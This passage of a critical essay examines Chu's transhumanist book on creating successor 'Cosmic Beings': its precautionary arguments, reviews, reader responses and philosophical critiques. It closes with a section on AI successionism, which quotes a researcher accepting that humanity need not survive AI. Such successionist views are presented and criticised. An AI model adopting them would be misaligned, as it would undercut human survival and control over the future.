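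The precautionary principle would forbid any attempt to create Cosmic Beings until supporters of the project had answered concerns about harm. According to Zimmerman, Chu replies that such a rule would have prevented many of the most beneficial technologies of the past 150 years. Other transhumanists had made similar arguments. Max More proposed a "proactionary principle", under which people should consider the downsides of restricting a technology as well as those of developing it. More and Vita-More included his essay on the principle in their 2013 anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

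This is a good reply to a strict rule, because nobody could have shown in 1903 that aeroplanes would be safe. Early ones killed many of their pilots, but after a crash other people could study the wreckage and build a better aeroplane. Governments were still able to ban leaded petrol after it had poisoned people for most of a century. Chu recommends this way of learning, which he calls "negative pragmatism" and sums up as "find out what is not working and get rid of it". But that may be impossible when what is not working is far more intelligent than its makers and has a will of its own.

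The record of the past 150 years is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if one of those inventions had ended humanity, nobody would be left to examine the record. A narrower rule could require answers in advance only when a mistake would leave no one able to correct it. This rule would have allowed the aeroplane and nearly all of Chu's other supporting examples, but it would still prohibit creating CoBe for now.

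Another two centuries of testing would hardly matter on the timescale Chu prefers, the 14 billion years of cosmic evolution. He wants to hurry because he expects machines to push people out of the economy otherwise, but that is a worry about human welfare, which he ranks below the cosmic goal.

### Three concessions and a covenant

Chu's three concessions bear on these risks. Conceding that the project might fail weakens his argument least, because people reasonably pursue many goals without a guarantee, though a failed attempt could still cause the social upheaval that Chu expects without producing any successors.

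Admitting that transhumanists may have misread evolution is more damaging, because the duty Chu proposes depends on that reading. If it is wrong, people could give up their place to beings that serve no cosmic purpose, and find out too late. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously should prefer steps that people can undo, such as trying reversible enhancements.

Chu has the totalitarian movements in mind when he warns against talk of destiny. The blog essay *Stalinism as Transhumanism* looks to the Soviet Union under Stalin to answer what part a revolutionary state should play in transhumanism and how open the movement should be to violence. Chu's dislike of central power is some protection against repeating Stalinism, but his call for fanatics is not, since Stalin had many fanatical followers. Even sympathetic readers easily slip into the language Chu warns against. Prisco, for example,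 describes the book's vision as a contemplation of "our transcendent destiny".

The phrase "new divine covenant", which the publisher apparently took from the book, raises a similar difficulty. In the Bible, a covenant is a solemn agreement in which God makes promises and people usually take on duties. It need not imply destiny, because the Israelites break theirs repeatedly, but the word leaves less room for Chu's doubts about evolution than it does for failure. The Israelites learn their duties from God, whereas Chu's readers must work theirs out from the history of the universe. His God is a creative principle, which cannot correct them or promise them anything in return. In Deuteronomy, Moses also extends the covenant to people who are not there to agree to it, as Chu would be doing to most people now alive.

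## How reviewers and readers received the book

Chu treats creating Cosmic Beings as a goal people must choose, so it matters whom he persuaded. Most of the published praise came from people already interested in transhumanism, several of whom had ties to the same institute.

The most substantial review is Zimmerman's, from September 2014. He thought the book might be the most important one in favour of transhumanism since *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil's 2005 book predicting that people and machines will merge. Kurzweil had caught the attention of Silicon Valley, and Zimmerman expected Chu to have a similar effect in industry and finance. He also considered Chu well placed to start high-level conversations between Chinese and Americans because of his background in both countries. Zimmerman believed these two peoples might be crucial to CoBe.

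No prominent banker or industrialist is known to have taken up Chu's goal, though executives may have read the book and discussed it privately. Zimmerman expected interest from such people because, he suggested, the elites to whom Chu in effect appeals might be especially aware of lacking a higher goal. He offered no evidence for this guess.

Zimmerman had also endorsed the book before his review appeared. His endorsement, which 33rd Square printed in March 2014, called it "the finest in this field" since Kurzweil's. The journal that carried his review belongs to the IEET, whose executive director, James Hughes, supplied another endorsement for the publisher's text in *About the Book*. Prisco, who reviewed the book for the IEET, describes Chu as an IEET affiliate scholar in a shorter notice on the book's Goodreads page.

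Zimmerman, Hughes and Prisco all belonged to a small circle with an interest in the book's success, so their praise should count for less than praise from reviewers with no ties to it. These connections don't make the praise insincere, and Zimmerman, who knows Nietzsche's work well, raises real objections to Chu's use of it.

### Reviews, awards and listings

The San Francisco Book Review gave Chu's book four stars out of five in March 2014. Its reviewer thought Chu was ahead of his time, wasn't sure how to categorise the book, and recommended it to science fiction fans, astronomers and explorers.

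The reviewer found no detailed account of how the change will occur and guessed at selective breeding, which could never produce the non-organic beings that Zimmerman describes. Chu's talk of evolution may have misled the reviewer. Still, a long book about humanity's successors should make clear whether they will be born or manufactured.

The same reviewer compares the book to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which the last human children merge into a cosmic mind and their parents are left with no future of their own. Nobody in the novel chooses this, whereas Chu wants people to choose their successors. Still, the parents' grief is a fair picture of what many readers would fear.

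Danaylov, who interviewed Chu for his podcast, called the book "one-of-a-kind" among the transhumanist works he owned. His warning that it is "definitely not an easy or quick read" is more useful than his praise, since a host has reason to praise a guest. Hughes, by contrast, found the book clearly written and accessible to the lay reader. Two of the Goodreads reviewers agreed more with Danaylov. One found the book long-winded, and the other regretted that Chu had spread his basic idea over hundreds of pages.

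At the 2014 Foreword INDIES, an awards programme for books from independent presses, Chu's book won gold in philosophy and an honourable mention in science. The higher award in philosophy suits the book, which contains far more philosophy than science. The judges thought well of it compared with the other entries, but the awards are not evidence that philosophers accept its argument.

The Christian Transhumanist Association gave the book a one-sentence listing, which is some evidence that Chu reached the religious readers he wanted, but these readers already accepted transhumanism. A favourable review in an ordinary church magazine would have been stronger evidence.

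### What ordinary readers made of it

Hostile reviews are scarce. Reviews of any kind in major newspapers or leading economics journals are hard to find, which suggests that the book made little impression outside futurist circles. Critics may have had answers to Chu and still ignored the book, because Origin Press was a small publisher and Kurzweil was a much better-known target for anyone who wanted to attack transhumanism in 2014.

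On the book-rating website Goodreads, 44 of 61 readers gave Chu's book four or five stars, and five gave it one or two. People rarely start a book of this length on the posthuman future unless the subject appeals to them, so these ratings are weak evidence of how the general public would respond. The written reviews are not all independent, either. In 2017, a reader who was about to interview Chu called it the most visionary book they had read in probably a decade.

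A reader named Miles wrote the most useful of these reviews, in July 2016. Miles, an atheist, admires the book's boldness and its insistence on evolution as "the best idea ever". Miles also credits Chu with recognising that success in evolution depends on the environment and doesn't make the winner best in any absolute sense, a point that critics of evolutionary thinking often accuse writers of missing. Recognising this strengthens Chu's biology but weakens his moral argument, because if evolution favours whatever fits the circumstances, its past results are a poor guide to what people ought to create.

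Miles's main complaint is about religious language. In passages Miles quotes, Chu writes that God is good because he provides an intelligible environment and sets cosmic evolution in motion, and that faith in God and faith in reason "are not that different". Miles answers that most believers mean a God who cares about them, and that Chu will not persuade them otherwise. Words such as "universe" and "hope" would have expressed the same ideas without provoking this dispute. But Chu may have needed the religious words, since few people have made great sacrifices for the universe. Miles partly concedes this at the start of the review, admitting that religions are unmatched at getting large groups to act together.

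Miles finds Chu insensitive about happiness, arguing that it is easy to look beyond comfort when one already has it, and that many people still work themselves to exhaustion for the security Chu takes for granted. Zimmerman's suggestion that elites feel the lack of a higher goal most keenly gives this complaint some support. Miles also denies that the cosmos wants anything. In Miles's view, people invented the goal of spreading through the galaxy, so it is no nobler than feeding and housing everyone, and which should come first depends on the circumstances. Miles would still find it "completely awesome" if our descendants managed it, but treats it as an ambition people are free to drop, while Chu considers it a duty.

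In the same review, Miles also criticizes Chu's reliance on "creative destruction", the economists' term for the way new products and industries wipe out old ones. Miles argues that if people are going to direct evolution consciously, they should try to keep the creation and reduce the destruction. Chu instead recommends producing many variants and eliminating most of them. Zimmerman also mentions creative destruction, as something economists see in any significant innovation.

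Miles also notes that Chu does not consider what follows if the galaxy is inhabited. Chu's argument is urgent partly because of the idea that self-conscious life may exist only on Earth. If such life is common, extinction would still be terrible for humanity, but CoBe would not be essential to the universe.

Anthony O'Connor's August 2021 review is openly hostile. O'Connor agrees that humans are probably a passing species but calls Chu's aim of making readers welcome this "insidious". O'Connor jokes that when the robots rise up, Chu will be no use in the trenches, because he will be against the back wall whining that they are "so much better than us". This is a crude caricature, since Chu calls humanity noble. But O'Connor does raise a step that Chu needs to defend, since a person can accept that something will replace us without agreeing to help it.

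Another reader, writing that May, sympathised with Chu but doubted that the proposal would gain wide support, arguing that if people resist vaccines, whose benefits are clear, they will hardly welcome beings that "surpass and then replace us". This is a good objection to Chu's hope that everyone will take part. It is a weaker objection to the project itself, because a determined minority could build CoBe without the rest, just as scientists developed vaccines without unanimous approval.

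### A later philosophical criticism

A few academic papers on human enhancement and on humanity's future in space have since discussed the book. In *Destiny and Desire*, an article for another IEET publication, the philosopher Blackford (2021) asks how people can sensibly choose radical enhancement, meaning changes that take human abilities far beyond their present limits. He is sympathetic to the idea. He sees nothing shameful in being dissatisfied with the human body and does not think anyone has a duty to remain human.

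The difficulty, in his view, is that such a change would also alter the values by which people later judged it. Becoming a parent also changes what a person cares about, but would-be parents can get some idea of what to expect by watching other parents. Nobody has yet been radically enhanced, so there is no one to watch. Blackford therefore wants people to start with moderate enhancement, stopping at intervals to assess the results and decide whether to continue.

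Blackford concludes that neither reason nor morality requires anyone to adopt a cosmic agenda. Chu's "manifesto" may capture some people's imaginations, he writes, but "the rest of us are under no obligation" to make it our own. His conclusion matters more than a rejection by an opponent of transhumanism would, because he shares much of Chu's hope. He can imagine radically enhanced people living on planets around distant stars, and calls such a future "a beginning of greater things". Miles also found no duty to pursue it.

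Blackford's advice to be cautious fits only part of Chu's project. A society that enhances its members in stages can stop if the early results are bad. Building an autonomous robot has no obvious intermediate stage at which the builders have become slightly more like the robot and can describe the change. If Blackford is right, the routes on Chu's list that start from living people are preferable.

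### AI successionism

The idea that humanity should make way for something greater now attracts more interest in the AI industry than it did in 2014. In May 2026 Vox published Samuel's report on AI successionism, for which she had attended a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences the previous September. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium around the idea of a "Worthy Successor", and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella held another such gathering in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to a 2025 *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

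Faggella's case closely resembles Chu's. He told the New York audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch carrying this flame, though perhaps not the best one. There is no evidence that he or other successionists took the idea from Chu, and a shared source is at least as likely. Zimmerman places Chu in a line of thinkers that includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected posthumans to transform the cosmos. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit also quotes Moravec's description of future machines as "our progeny".

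The clearest difference concerns human survival. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that people need not survive, because AI systems learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." Samuel could name only the keynote speakers, so nobody can ask the researcher whether he meant it or how many colleagues agree. Chu has said nothing so extreme in his interviews, and he presents the posthuman future as good for humans too. But he gives people no protection if their successors disagree, and the reader who worried about vaccines came away expecting CoBe to replace us.

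Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Chu answers this objection about consent better than most, because he wants to persuade people and rejects talk of destiny. But he also welcomes fanatics who find a permissive country, which weakens his answer considerably. Faggella defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" it to decide the future of life. Taken seriously, this definition gives the person addressed a veto, which Chu's definition of a CoBe does not. Faggella's definition doesn't settle how many people have to prefer the successor, or who asks them.

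Kulveit mainly tries to explain why successionism spreads. Kulveit argues that people who build AI while believing it could be disastrous are under psychological strain, and that an ideology that makes them heroes of cosmic history relieves it. A commenter replied that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that one could write a similar essay about AI safety. The complaint is fair, although Kulveit adds some direct counter-arguments at the end. The theory explains little about Chu, who took up these questions long before the current AI boom. It may help explain why the idea now draws full rooms in New York and San Francisco, when Chu's book attracted only a few dozen Goodreads ratings.

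Chu's book and successionism both draw on religion. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Samuel reports that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive toward more intelligent systems. On the Vox podcast The Gray Area, she and the host, Sean Illing, discussed how successionism borrows old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence, and why AI is a dangerous thing to worship. Chu names the traditions he borrows from, and asks people to honour a creative principle rather than a machine. He is easier to argue with because he names his sources, so a Christian or a Taoist can check what he has done to their beliefs.

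It also exposes him to correction from religious authorities. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Samuel quotes, Pope Leo tells Catholics that they have a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human" in the age of AI. Chu could reply that making successors is the most human thing people can do, but a Catholic who takes the Pope literally would have to reject that argument.
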